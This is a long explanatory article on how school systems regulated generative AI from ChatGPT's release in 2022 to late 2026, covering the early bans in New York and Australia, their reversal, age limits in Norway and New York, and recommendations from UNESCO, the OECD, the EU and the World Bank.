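# Generative AI in schools: how education systems moved from bans to regulated use

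## Who decides what schools may use, and what generative AI changed

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, school systems have had to decide whether pupils and teachers may use generative AI, and on what terms. Several systems blocked ChatGPT within months. Most later moved to regulated use, which means that pupils or teachers may use generative AI under stated conditions of age, tool, task or supervision. In 2026, however, Norway and New York City barred younger pupils from almost all use, while other governments were widening access.

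### What the software does

A generative AI program learns patterns from a very large stock of existing material and produces something new in response to a user's typed request, called a prompt. The *Digital Education Outlook* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026) contrasts this with older AI, which predicts, classifies or recommends. Schools already used older AI before 2022, for instance in tutoring programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises to a pupil's performance, or in systems that flag pupils at risk of dropping out. Each of those tools performs one task, whereas a chatbot can respond on any subject and handle follow-up questions. It works from probabilities, so the same request gives slightly different answers each time, and some answers are fluent but false, a fault known as hallucination.

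A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a generative AI product for any user and any task. An educational AI tool is one designed for teaching. The OECD's examples include Khanmigo, a tutor for pupils, and Socratic Playground, which leads a learner through a sequence of questions before revealing any of the answer. The two kinds of product differ more in design than in technology, since a developer can configure a general-purpose model to behave as a tutor. Tools also differ in who uses them. Pupils use student-facing tools themselves, while other tools are only for teachers or administrators.

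### Who makes the rules

National ministries of education, or their state and provincial counterparts in federal countries, generally control laws, funding allocation and national examinations. Local authorities and schools commonly share decisions about staff, and schools choose textbooks and teaching methods. The OECD's *Education organisation and governance* describes this as the usual division of powers. As a result, local authorities and schools mostly chose classroom software before 2022.

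Examination boards and data-protection authorities have powers that apply across these levels. An examination board decides what counts as malpractice in its own papers, so its rule on AI applies in every school that enters candidates. England's Department for Education set out its position on generative AI in October 2023 and referred schools to the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, on formal assessments. Vidal, Vincent-Lancrin and Yun record this in an OECD comparison of 18 countries and jurisdictions from early 2024. A data-protection authority has no say over teaching, but it enforces the law on personal information in schools as it does elsewhere, and can act against a tool that mishandles pupils' data. All 17 governments that reported their priorities for the OECD comparison named data protection and privacy, and 13 put it in their top three.

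How much an education ministry can decide varies widely between countries. The OECD's *Indicator D6. Who makes key decisions in education systems?* (2018) covers 23 decisions about public lower secondary schools and identifies who made each one in 2017. On average, schools made 34% of the decisions, central or state governments another 34%, local authorities 13% and regional authorities 5%. Several levels made most of the rest together. Central or state governments made more than three quarters of the decisions in Luxembourg, Mexico and Portugal, while schools made two thirds or more in the Czech Republic and the Netherlands.

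France has a centralised school system, and in 2025 it published a national framework that clarifies the permitted uses of generative AI in school. The United States is a federal country where local districts make most of the decisions that the OECD counted. A presidential order in 2025 created a task force to coordinate federal efforts and promote AI in the curriculum. By then, states such as California and Oregon had issued their own guidance, and Oregon's included points for school districts to consider when writing their strategies. New York City set the rule that applied to its twelve-year-olds in September 2026. The rule covers nearly 600,000 pupils, according to New Vision's *New York bans AI use for students until high school* (2026), and neighbouring districts may have different rules.

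Federal countries do not always leave school decisions to local bodies, though. In Germany central or state government makes most of the decisions, and in schooling that largely means the states, so the country looks more like a set of centralised systems side by side. The averages also do not predict which level of government will act on a particular matter. In Norway no single level made more than 35% of the decisions in 2017, but central or state government made all the decisions on programmes of study. The prime minister announced the near-ban on AI for elementary pupils in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026).

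### From statute to guidance

The strongest instrument is a statute, a law that a parliament passes and courts enforce. The European Union's AI Act is similarly binding across the member states, but Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, points out that it does not apply to the pupils who use the tools. The next strongest is a regulation, a binding rule that a ministry or agency issues under powers from a statute. As of early 2024, Vidal and colleagues found no country or jurisdiction among the 18 they examined that had passed a specific regulation on generative AI in education, though France and Korea had proposals awaiting approval.

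A curriculum order sets out what schools must teach. It can require lessons about AI, but it does not by itself permit or forbid any tool. A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet before a school or authority will buy from it, such as a rule on where the company stores pupils' data. Even a strict condition can have limited reach, because it applies only to purchases.

Guidance is official advice to schools that is not legally binding. Nine of the 18 had published some by early 2024, and seven were drafting new or updated texts. Schools were responsible for setting their own rules in nine of the 18, including some that had published guidance. Two years later, the OECD still described guidance as the most common immediate response to generative AI.

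Guidance can have more force in practice than in law, because much of it restates binding rules. The 2023 English paper covers personal data protection and refers to *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, which is statutory guidance. A school that ignores the paper's advice still has to obey the law behind it. A district's instruction to its own schools, such as New York City's, is harder to classify, because no legislature passed it but it comes from the authority that runs the schools.

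UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is one of two international bodies that write a great deal about AI in schools but do not decide what schools may use. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) bars it from intervening in matters that are essentially within its members' domestic jurisdiction, partly to preserve the diversity of their educational systems. UNESCO can advise a ministry but cannot impose a standard on it.

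The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects statistics, compares policies and runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Its members can agree on binding decisions, but its general instrument on AI is a non-binding recommendation. The *Digital Education Outlook* carries a notice that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. Any influence either body has over classrooms comes from ministries that choose to follow its advice.

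### Why chatbots escaped the usual controls

Most of these instruments rest on the assumption that a school, or some authority above it, chooses the technology. That was a fair assumption for earlier classroom software, because somebody had to find the money, sign a contract and install the program, and an official or head teacher could refuse at each step.

Chatbots bypassed these steps because people could use them without going through a school. The OECD notes that general-purpose products usually come in free versions, so anyone with a suitable device and a connection can use them whether or not a school provides them. They also require no training or coding skill, which the OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) links to their rapid spread. The OECD's summary of the *Outlook* describes generative AI as "largely used beyond institutional control".

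The surveys that the OECD collected suggest how far this had gone by 2024, with the caution that pupils were reporting on themselves:

- In Switzerland, a representative survey of 8- to 18-year-olds put weekly use at about 8% in primary school, 30% in lower secondary and around half in general upper secondary. Use at home followed a similar pattern, at roughly 9%, 33% and 54%.
- In Estonia, 74% of lower secondary and 90% of upper secondary students said that they used AI tools to support their studies.
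- Across seven European countries, 48% of 12- to 17-year-olds had used ChatGPT. Almost half of those had done so on a teacher's instruction, which leaves a slight majority who had not.

A school can block a website on its own network and laptops but can do little about a student's phone at home. All 18 governments in the comparison by Vidal and colleagues reported that generative AI was already in use in their schools, whatever the rules were. Only Sweden forbade it for homework, and the researchers observe that enforcing this would take detection software that schools rarely have.

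With the purchasing step gone, some of the power to set rules passed to the companies. At the time of that comparison, OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13 from ChatGPT and required a parent's or guardian's approval up to 18. Japan and the Flemish Community of Belgium asked schools to follow each tool's terms of service, so an American company in effect set the age limit for ChatGPT in Japanese classrooms. Suppliers also decide which controls a school gets. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google planned to give schools an "on/off" switch for AI. A school that wants to allow AI for one kind of work but not another would need the supplier to build finer controls.

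### Four questions to ask of any rule

A ban is a rule that forbids generative AI for a stated group, tool, place or task, so the word "ban" means very little unless all four are specified.

Which pupils may use generative AI usually depends on their age. An age limit bars pupils below a certain age or school grade from using it, or allows them to use it only under supervision. From late August 2026, Norway's rule bars children aged 6 to 13 from using generative AI tools in school and allows 14- to 16-year-olds to use them only under a teacher's supervision, according to *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (Stan, 2026).

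A government can publish a list of tools that schools may use. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026) reports that the education ministry of the United Arab Emirates has named 12 for classroom use, including ChatGPT, Gemini and the design program Canva. A government can also set a product standard that any AI tool must meet before schools should use it, or it can buy, build or license the tools itself, as Korea has done with AI tutors. A rule that doesn't specify which tools it covers quickly causes trouble. New York City's ban covers student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, the school year in which most pupils turn 14, but Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) found that it was still unclear which tools were affected days before classes began.

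Rules on place distinguish the classroom, where a teacher can see the screen, from the home and the examination hall. The most detailed rules concern the task. Under Japan's 2023 guidelines, teachers should advise pupils against using generative AI for graded work. Pupils may use it for ungraded assignments if they verify their sources and state which tool and prompts they used. The Emirati ministry has also issued guidelines on assignments and projects, which Halawa (2026) reported in late November 2026 in *UAE issues AI guidelines for school assignments and projects*.

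Regulated use means answering the same four questions with conditions instead of a refusal, as in a ban. One rulebook can contain both. Norway's bans use at one end of the age range and regulates it at the other, so sorting countries into those that ban and those that permit loses most of the information. Bans also differ in duration. A moratorium is a ban announced as temporary and subject to review, and New York City's is to last one year.

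A government may want all pupils to learn AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to understand, use and judge AI, whether or not it allows chatbots in lessons. China's education ministry published a national framework for AI literacy on 30 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026).

### The course of policy, November 2022 to December 2026

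| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public | OECD |
| Early 2023 | Several school systems block ChatGPT | – |
| 4 July 2023 | Japan issues temporary guidelines for primary and secondary schools | Vidal and colleagues |
| 26 October 2023 | England's Department for Education sets out its position | Vidal and colleagues |
| Early 2024 | Nine of 18 countries and jurisdictions have guidance; none has passed a specific regulation | Vidal and colleagues |
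| 2025 | France, Italy and Ireland publish national frameworks or guidance; a US presidential order promotes AI education | OECD |
| 2025–26 | Estonia starts its AI Leap programme in upper secondary schools | OECD |
| 19 June 2026 | Norway announces a near-ban for pupils aged 6 to 13 | Stan |
| 2 September 2026 | New York City announces a one-year ban through eighth grade | New Vision |
| Late November 2026 | The United Arab Emirates issues guidelines on assignments and projects | Halawa |
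| 30 November 2026 | China publishes a framework for AI literacy | Global Times |

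## The bans of 2023 and why most were lifted

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, weeks after its release. New York City, the largest, followed in early January 2023, and by February five of Australia's six states had done the same in government schools. Nearly all of these bans were network blocks, in which a school system's web filter stops a listed site from loading on the system's devices and internet connections.

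### New York City

New York's education department blocked ChatGPT, but no other AI tool, on its devices and networks. The block covered pupils and teachers and applied to every kind of task. A spokesperson told Chalkbeat that the department acted because of harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content. The spokesperson said ChatGPT might give quick answers but did not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. The department's statement did not mention cheating, which many teachers feared most. Schools that wanted to study the technology could request access, and pupils could still reach the site with their own devices and connections.

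The city reversed course in May 2023. Its schools chancellor, David Banks, explained why in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, an essay published on 18 May. He played down the original measure, which had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox but let schools request access. He called the initial caution justified, but wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. His staff had talked to technology industry leaders and, "most importantly", to the city's own teachers, some of whom were already using the software. At one middle school in Queens, pupils asked ChatGPT questions and checked whether the answers were accurate, while teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading.

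In place of the block, Banks promised a toolkit for lessons about AI, examples of successful use and a shared repository of what schools had learned. He announced no conditions on age, tool or task, so New York went from a block to encouragement with little regulated use in between. Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023) reported that the city did not announce an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach until October. By September 2024, Banks was telling administrators and union leaders that AI could "revolutionize" the school system, according to Chalkbeat's *AI's new role in NYC schools?* (2024).

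### The Australian states

In Australia, one decision by a state education department covers every government school in the state. New South Wales, the most populous state, blocked ChatGPT in time for the return to school in late January 2023. SBS quoted an official as saying the block would stay in place "while we review" safe and appropriate use. Queensland and Tasmania had joined by 27 January (Pearlman, 2023, *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools*). Western Australia blocked the site from the start of the school year to stop pupils submitting AI-generated work, the state teachers' union reported in Western Teacher's *WA schools and the use of AI*. Victoria followed in February with a ban that The Canberra Times described as interim. It covered staff as well as students, according to 3AW's *Victorian state schools ban ChatGPT AI tool*.

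Victoria and Tasmania justified their blocks by citing OpenAI's terms of service, which required users to be at least 18. By July, as The Conversation noted, the terms allowed users from 13 with their parents' consent, so this reason no longer applied to most secondary pupils.

South Australia was the only state that did not ban generative AI in its public schools, though pupils could not use it for exams or graded work. The education minister, Blair Boyer, wanted schools to teach both the "upsides" and the "pitfalls". In July 2023 the state announced an eight-week trial of EdChat in eight public high schools. EdChat is an educational AI tool that the state's Department for Education developed with Microsoft. It can respond with a hint or a counter-question where ChatGPT would simply answer. In *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025), the department announced that all public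 secondary students would get EdChat.

The other states did not all reopen access in the same way:

- Western Australia lifted its ban in May 2023. The Conversation specifies that the change was for teachers, a limit that InnovationAus' *SA public schools trial ‘safe’ AI-powered chatbot in nation first* does not mention.
- Queensland tried out Cerego, a quiz-based learning platform that uses generative AI, with 500 students and 25 teachers in ten schools, according to the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence trial in Queensland state schools* (2023).
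- New South Wales built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. The NSW Department of Education tested it in 16 schools in early 2024, then in 50, and has since opened it to public school students from Year 5 to Year 12.
- Victoria now sets conditions. The Victorian Department of Education requires schools to direct staff and students not to enter personal information into any generative AI tool.

The Australian Capital Territory was still restricting students' access to generative AI on its networks in December 2023, two months after all of Australia's education ministers had agreed on a national framework. According to Riotact, the restricted products by then included Google Bard, Bing Chat and image generators such as Midjourney.

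### Other American districts

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on all its networks and devices to "protect academic honesty" while it assessed risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. By August 2023 its superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. Seattle also blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and a spokesperson said the district required "original thought and original work" from students. District Administration reported that Seattle blocked six other sites too, including the writing tools Jasper and Rytr. Fairfax County, Virginia, cited the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law on internet filtering, saying the chatbot might be unsuitable for minors.

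Some blocks were closer to routine network management than to education policy. Baltimore County told Chalkbeat that it had blocked ChatGPT on student devices but had not created or changed any policy because of it. In North Carolina, larger districts, which manage more devices and rely more on filters, were "more locked down", and the districts that left ChatGPT open were mainly smaller ones, according to Axios' *Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools devices don’t allow access to ChatGPT, but should they?* (2023). If that pattern held elsewhere, a block partly reflected how a district already ran its network.

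### The argument for a ban

Anyone who wants schools to block ChatGPT outright, whatever reasons they emphasise, has to defend three claims:

1. Pupils' use of ChatGPT harms their learning or leads them to cheat.
2. A ban reduces that use.
3. No milder rule would do as well.

Officials had almost no evidence that ChatGPT harmed learning when New York acted, because it was only about five weeks old. It was reasonable to worry that pupils would lose practice if a program wrote their essays, but nobody had yet measured the effect. There is some survey evidence on cheating. Researchers at Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford University, found that the share of US high school students who admit to cheating had stayed around 60% to 70% for years and did not rise after ChatGPT's launch, according to a syndicated article carried by KVIA, a local broadcaster. Students could still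 have changed how they cheat without changing that share, because a pupil who switched from copying a friend to copying a chatbot would be counted once either way.

### Does a network block reduce use?

Critics found the most to dispute in the claim that a ban reduces use, although it looks like the safest of the three. Much of the alarm concerned essays and homework, which pupils can write at home on their own devices, beyond the reach of a school network block. The block applies in the classroom, where a teacher already has at least some chance of seeing the screen. Western Australia's director general of education, Lisa Rodgers, conceded the point while explaining why teachers might as well use ChatGPT to prepare materials: "We can’t stop what people are doing outside of school."

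A YouthInsight survey in June 2023 found that 70% of Australians aged 14 to 17 had used ChatGPT, 59% for schoolwork or study and 42% to complete assignments. At a time when most states had bans, The Conversation cited these figures as a sign that bans were problematic. The figures show that the blocks failed to keep ChatGPT away from schoolwork, but not how much students would have used it without them. The sample was national, and Australia's private schools were exempt from the state bans. The figures also do not separate one-time use from weekly use. Comparing pupils in South Australia with pupils in neighbouring states, before and after January 2023, would have been much more informative.

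Pupils could also switch to another product. Seattle anticipated this with its list of seven sites, and by the end of the year the Australian Capital Territory was restricting image generators as well as text tools. In *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?*, a commentary for the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, Ta and West (2023) argued that districts could not practically keep up with the growing number of AI writing tools. Administrators can block whole categories of site, but they then have to decide what to do when ordinary school software adds AI features.

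Vitomir Kovanovic, an expert on online learning at the University of South Australia, called the bans "symbolic". That is probably a fair description of the filter, but even a symbolic ban can change behaviour. Some pupils will avoid a tool because their school disapproves of it, even when they could easily open it at home. Disapproval also discourages teachers, and Ta and West report that restrictions on students held back teachers' adoption. So a block may well have reduced total use somewhat, while cutting supervised use in lessons by more than unsupervised use at home. An official worried about pupils handing in a machine's work as their own would want the larger cut to be in unsupervised use.

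The equity objection follows from the same gap in coverage. New York's restriction applied to department devices as well as department networks, so a school laptop gave no access even on a family's own connection. Pupils who depended on school equipment lost nearly all access, while those with a personal phone or computer lost very little. The size of this difference depends on how many pupils have no other device. Australia also had a divide between private schools, which could continue using generative AI, and government schools, which could not. The NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool* later gave bridging the digital divide as one reason for supplying a chatbot to every public school.

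This objection is weakened by its assumption that access to ChatGPT benefits pupils. If unsupervised use damages learning, the block still treated pupils unequally, but it protected those who had only a school laptop and left their better-equipped classmates exposed. The equity argument therefore cannot settle whether to ban ChatGPT, because whether it favours a ban depends on how the tool affects learning.

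### Milder rules and temporary blocks

In January 2023, critics of the bans proposed alternatives. Julie McGonigle, head of St Andrew's Cathedral School in Sydney, described assignments that pupils begin in class and submit in draft, so that a very different final version would raise suspicion. Kovanovic suggested setting tasks that a chatbot handles badly, such as a summary of a classroom discussion. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, wanted classes to take a "baseline" answer from ChatGPT and work out how to improve it. All of these take more of a teacher's time than a filter does, which may explain why a large department would choose the filter first.

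South Australia's EdChat pilot comes closest to a test of a milder rule. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Integration practices and policies*, the state's education department told a parliamentary inquiry that the content filters worked, usage was high, and teachers and students enjoyed the tool and found it useful. The pilot did not compare these students with students whose schools blocked AI, so it does not show whether they learned more or cheated less.

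The strongest defence of the early bans is that many were meant to be temporary. Los Angeles, New South Wales and Victoria all presented theirs as a pause for review, though none published an end date. A temporary ban is much easier to justify than a permanent one, because officials have to show only that they need time to work out a policy and that pupils will lose little from a few months without ChatGPT on school equipment. Both claims were plausible in January 2023, but the defence weakens with each term that passes without a decision.

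### Why officials changed course

When officials imposed the bans, they already knew that students could get round them, so the difficulty of enforcement does not explain the reversals, although it is often cited. Chalkbeat's first report on New York's decision, in January, noted that students could use another device or connection, and Banks did not give this as a reason when he changed his mind in May. The closest example to this explanation comes from Clifton, New Jersey, where the superintendent, Danny Robertozzi, had banned ChatGPT in the belief that it would be "the end of education as we know it". By spring, according to Edutopia (2023), it was clear that AI was not going away, and teachers and students in the district were clamouring to use it.

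Robertozzi began to wonder whether the restriction was doing pupils a disservice, and the district allowed limited use of a handful of AI tools. That fits a different explanation, and the best documented one, that officials came to see benefits. Banks pointed to what teachers in his schools were doing. In Walla Walla, a district in Washington state that banned ChatGPT in February 2023 and later relented, the technology director told the Whitman Wire that he was "a little bit embarrassed" about the block. These are officials' own accounts of their decisions, and an official who reverses a policy has an incentive to describe the change as learning. They cited examples and expected benefits, but none claimed a measured learning gain.

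There is also evidence that educators had contact with technology companies, though contact does not show pressure. Banks wrote that his team had talked to industry leaders about their platforms before the reversal, and Ta and West describe meetings between industry representatives and educators. Microsoft helped to build South Australia's chatbot. According to CBS News' *Will A.I. replace standardized tests at NYC schools?*, Banks was assembling an advisory panel of about 25 people in September 2024, including representatives of companies like Microsoft. He had unblocked ChatGPT more than a year earlier, so the panel cannot have caused that decision. Technology companies are also connected to the debate less directly, through funding. Brookings, which published Ta and West's case against bans, discloses that Meta and Google are among its unrestricted donors and states that donations do not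 influence its findings.

There is even less evidence that employers played a role. Banks, Kovanovic and Boyer all cited pupils' future jobs, but they were making their own predictions about work, and none named an employer who had asked for a change. This evidence suggests that the American bans were reversed mainly because officials' expectations changed. Vendors were involved in the discussions, but their influence is unknown. New South Wales and Queensland differed in turning to products designed for education, which suggests that they had objected more to an open consumer chatbot than to generative AI itself.

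### How much prohibition there was

"From bans to regulated use" describes Australia well and New York fairly well, but it is misleading for most other places. Chalkbeat's January 2023 survey gave the positions of eight large American districts besides New York, and only Los Angeles and Baltimore County had blocked ChatGPT, while Chicago and Philadelphia had not. In August 2023, Ta and West sorted districts into those that banned generative AI, those that integrated it and those that were reviewing it. They put most districts in the last group, which had yet to act, and cited a national survey in which 72% of teachers had received no guidance. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), which covers the new restrictions of September 2026, also observes that most American districts had shied away from forbidding use.

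Some countries, such as Japan, began with guidelines rather than a ban. The New York block is prominent partly because of its news coverage. Banks counted more than 1,000 articles about it in under five months.

Most American school districts with formal AI guidelines had not banned AI first; they previously had no rule on it. According to testimony to the US Senate HELP Committee, which handles education, 79% of districts had such guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier.

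## What UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union recommend

UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in 2023 and found that fewer than 10% had policies or formal guidance on generative AI, largely because their countries had no national regulations, according to The Silo's *Seven Steps For Countries To Regulate Generative AI In Education*. UNESCO published the first global guidance on the subject that September. The OECD, the European Union and the World Bank have since issued their own.

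None of this advice is binding on ministries. All four bodies want governments to train teachers, and none recommends a general ban or unrestricted use. They differ on who should use the software first and what governments should demand from the companies that sell it.

### UNESCO's seven steps

UNESCO released its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* on 7 September 2023, during its first Digital Learning Week, a conference in Paris. In June it had warned that schools were taking up generative AI too quickly and with too little public scrutiny, StateScoop reported. The September press release from UNESCO (2023) carried the headline that governments "must quickly regulate" the technology in schools. The guidance sets out seven steps for governments:

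1. Adopt data-protection rules, either by endorsing international or regional ones or by writing national ones.
2. Adopt or revise a national AI strategy, and fund it.
3. Put specific regulations on the ethics of AI into force.
4. Adjust or enforce copyright law to deal with the material that companies train AI on and the content that AI produces.
5. Draw up regulatory frameworks for generative AI.
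6. Build the capacity of schools and other institutions to use generative AI properly.
7. Reflect on what generative AI means in the long term for teaching, assessment, research and copyright.

Only the last two of UNESCO's seven steps are mainly about education. The first five require action by a parliament or several ministries together, so an education minister who accepted all seven could have started on little besides teacher training. UNESCO put general law first because, it said, the lack of national regulation in most countries left users' data unprotected and schools largely unprepared to check the tools. But legislation takes years, and pupils were already using ChatGPT.

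UNESCO asked governments to consider a minimum age of 13 for using AI in classrooms, and asked schools to validate AI systems before pupils use them, according to UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*.

UNESCO calls its approach "human-centred", meaning that it is based on human agency, inclusion, equity, gender equality, linguistic and cultural diversity, and a plurality of opinions. Agency means that the pupil does the thinking and a person makes the decisions; as UNESCO put it, AI "must not usurp human intelligence". UNESCO also urges countries to make sure that technology never replaces in-person teaching led by a teacher. A tool that works well only in English falls short on linguistic diversity. To validate a tool, a school should check both whether it is ethically acceptable and whether it is useful for teaching.

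These values can conflict. A chatbot that explains algebra in a pupil's home language supports inclusion, but if it also solves the problems for the pupil, it weakens the pupil's agency. Listing both values doesn't settle which matters more, so a ministry has to decide.

### The ministers' statement of 2026

UNESCO's 2025 volume *AI and the Future of Education* was more a contribution to debate than a set of instructions. According to UN DESA's *UNESCO’s Digital Learning Week 2025* (2025), UNESCO invited 21 thinkers, leaders and policymakers to give their views on AI in the classroom for that year's event. The volume presents education as a public good and objects to accounts of AI that put speed, scale and efficiency first, often under the influence of commercial interests. It proposes a "dialogic commons", roughly a shared space where countries and disciplines can debate the issue.

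The idea of a public good returned in September 2026 in a form closer to policy. At that month's Digital Learning Week, ministers and delegates from 23 countries adopted a Ministerial Statement on safeguarding education as a common good in the age of AI. Its eight priorities appear in 穆 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, a report for the newspaper China Education Daily:

1. Set public-interest conditions for the use of AI in education, including auditable systems and portable data.
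2. Teach learners and teachers the digital, media and AI literacy they need to use AI critically.
3. Make teacher preparation and professional development a precondition for developing, deploying and using AI.
4. Promote AI that suits the age and development of children and young people.
5. Give priority to governing education data, including the data that AI systems generate as well as what pupils and teachers enter.
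6. Make inclusive and multilingual design a firm condition for AI, and get better at evaluating systems against users' languages, abilities and circumstances.
7. Seek to assess the full cost of a system before adopting it. This covers connectivity, devices, local adaptation, exchange-rate risk, teacher training and the cost of leaving the system later.
8. Strengthen governments' own capacity to evaluate and monitor AI systems and, where necessary, to stop using them.

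A system is auditable if someone other than its supplier can inspect how it behaves and what it does with pupils' records. Data is portable if a school can take those records with it when it changes supplier. A ministry faces exchange-rate risk when it collects taxes in its own currency but pays an American company in dollars, because the bill rises if that currency falls, even if usage stays the same.

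The statement puts unusual emphasis on how a government can leave a contract. Portable data, exit costs and the capacity to withdraw a system appear under separate priorities, but they depend on each other. A ministry will find it very hard to withdraw a system if it cannot recover its pupils' records or has never worked out what switching would cost.

The commitments are weak, however. In 穆's account, the ministers "seek" to work out the full cost of a system and promise only to build the capacity to withdraw one. They name no finding, such as a failure to improve test results, that would oblige a government to act. The 23 countries are also a small minority of UNESCO's more than 190 member states.

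Earlier in 2026, UNESCO, the children's agency UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union published a charter with more practical detail for ministries that run their own learning platforms. The charter calls for teacher-led learning, open standards and public control of the data these platforms generate, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU publish Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms* (2026).

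### Whether pupils should use it, and when

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* of January 2026 recommends that pupils build knowledge and skills first without generative AI, then with educational AI tools, and then with general-purpose ones. The OECD recommends this order because pupils who hand a task to a general-purpose chatbot tend to produce better work without learning more. It wants schools to use generative AI selectively, for a teaching purpose, and in ways that do not replace pupils' mental effort.

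The OECD's summary gives no ages for this order, so a minister could cite it either for or against Norway's ban. If the stages are periods of schooling, a primary pupil would use no generative AI, a younger teenager would use a tutoring program and an older one would use ChatGPT, which is close to an age limit. If they are steps within a topic, a ten-year-old could learn long division on paper and practise it with a tutoring program the following week.

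Schooling is a national responsibility in the European Union, so EU institutions mostly advise. By late April 2026, all delegations to the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, had agreed on the wording of draft conclusions on teachers and AI, which ministers were due to approve on 11 May (Europeiska unionens råd's *Utkast till rådets slutsatser om lärare i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder* (2026)). The draft lists eight things that AI could strengthen, such as resources for pupils with disabilities and early detection of gaps in learning, and eight concerns, including a dependence on AI tools that gradually erodes critical thinking. The Council's position is that schools should use AI where it adds pedagogical value.

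The European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a similar position from a review of research. Whether generative AI helps learning "ultimately depends on how the technology is used", according to the abstract of its *Friend or foe?* (2026). The Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) is more specific for ministries deciding which uses to allow. Students are more likely to benefit when AI supports their own thinking, and educational tools generally produce better learning than general-purpose ones. The Commission also calls for large, representative and long-running studies in European schools, which implies that it doesn't yet know the long-term effects.

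The World Bank starts from money. Its 2026 working paper, *Costing AI Use in Education in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, proposes three phases, which 央广网's *世界银行倡导分阶段部署人工智能教育应用* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes:

- In the first phase a government gives AI tools to teachers, to cut paperwork and help them teach.
- In the second it extends AI to some pupils, chosen by grade, subject or region, for example where pupils have fallen behind or teachers are scarce.
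- In the third it builds AI into the curriculum, assessment, student services and administration across the whole system.

The phases do not have to follow a strict order. A ministry can develop administrative systems, such as early warnings about pupils at risk, during any phase, because officials use these systems and classrooms do not have to be ready for them.

The World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education* says that a fear of missing out drives many quick deployments, but that doing nothing could leave poorer countries further behind. It also recommends that ministries compare the cost of AI with the cost of continuing as they are. To meet the United Nations' education goal by 2030, sub-Saharan Africa would need to spend an extra $6.4 billion a year on primary teachers and $38.7 billion on secondary teachers. The comparison favours AI only if the software can do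 some of those teachers' work. The Bank describes the evidence on cost-effectiveness in poorer countries as very limited.

| | UNESCO | OECD | EU (Council) | World Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default stance | Regulate and check the tool first | Learn without it first, then use it selectively | Use it where it adds pedagogical value | Start small and expand on evidence |
| Age | Consider a limit of 13 (2023); AI that suits age and development (2026) | Age-appropriate tools | Age-appropriate guidance, supervision and tools | No limit; pupils join by grade, subject or region |
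| Teachers | Training comes before deployment | Co-designers who keep their agency | Professionals whose judgement AI must not replace | First users |
| Vendors | Ethical duties (2023); auditable systems and portable data (2026) | Clear expectations on privacy, safety, bias testing and transparency | No new duties; the binding ones are in the AI Act | Flexible contracts, with payment by use or by results |

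### Why all four begin with teachers

The World Bank argues for starting with teachers mainly because of cost. Schools used to buy computers and software outright, and later paid flat subscriptions. Suppliers of generative AI often charge by use, so the bill rises with every question a pupil asks, and the World Bank's *Budgeting for AI in education* warns of unpredictable bills. A tool for teachers has far fewer users and needs fewer devices than one for pupils.

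Mongolia is following this pattern. According to the World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems*, it is phasing in an assistant that drafts lesson plans and practice questions for mathematics in grades 1 to 5. Panama has also started with teachers, but it is buying new hardware, whereas the Bank advises countries to build on what they already have. Its education ministry announced that it would spend $26.6 million, or about $490 per teacher, on 54,000 laptops with built-in AI that also work offline, according to the China Youth Daily article *多国教育部长共议* (李 and 乔, 2026).

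UNESCO's main concern is readiness. In 2023 only seven countries reported having or developing AI training programmes for teachers. In TALIS 2024, the OECD's international survey of teachers, only 29.7% of EU teachers had taken part in professional development on AI for teaching and learning. If the 23 ministers meant "precondition" literally, a country with so few trained teachers would have to keep AI out of most of its classrooms until more were trained. It seems more likely that governments will train teachers and introduce tools at the same time, treating training as a target instead of a precondition.

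The OECD and the Council are more concerned with teachers' professional standing. In 2023 the OECD published guidelines on AI in education, written with Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. They called for teachers to keep their professional agency and to help create the tools. The 2026 *Outlook* repeats the call for co-design. The Council wants AI tools that support teachers without replacing or isolating them. It asks member states to involve teachers in creating and evaluating AI projects, and to consider how AI affects workload and working conditions. It also asks the Commission to promote its recently updated ethical guidelines on AI and data, which address teachers directly. The Commission first issued those guidelines in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

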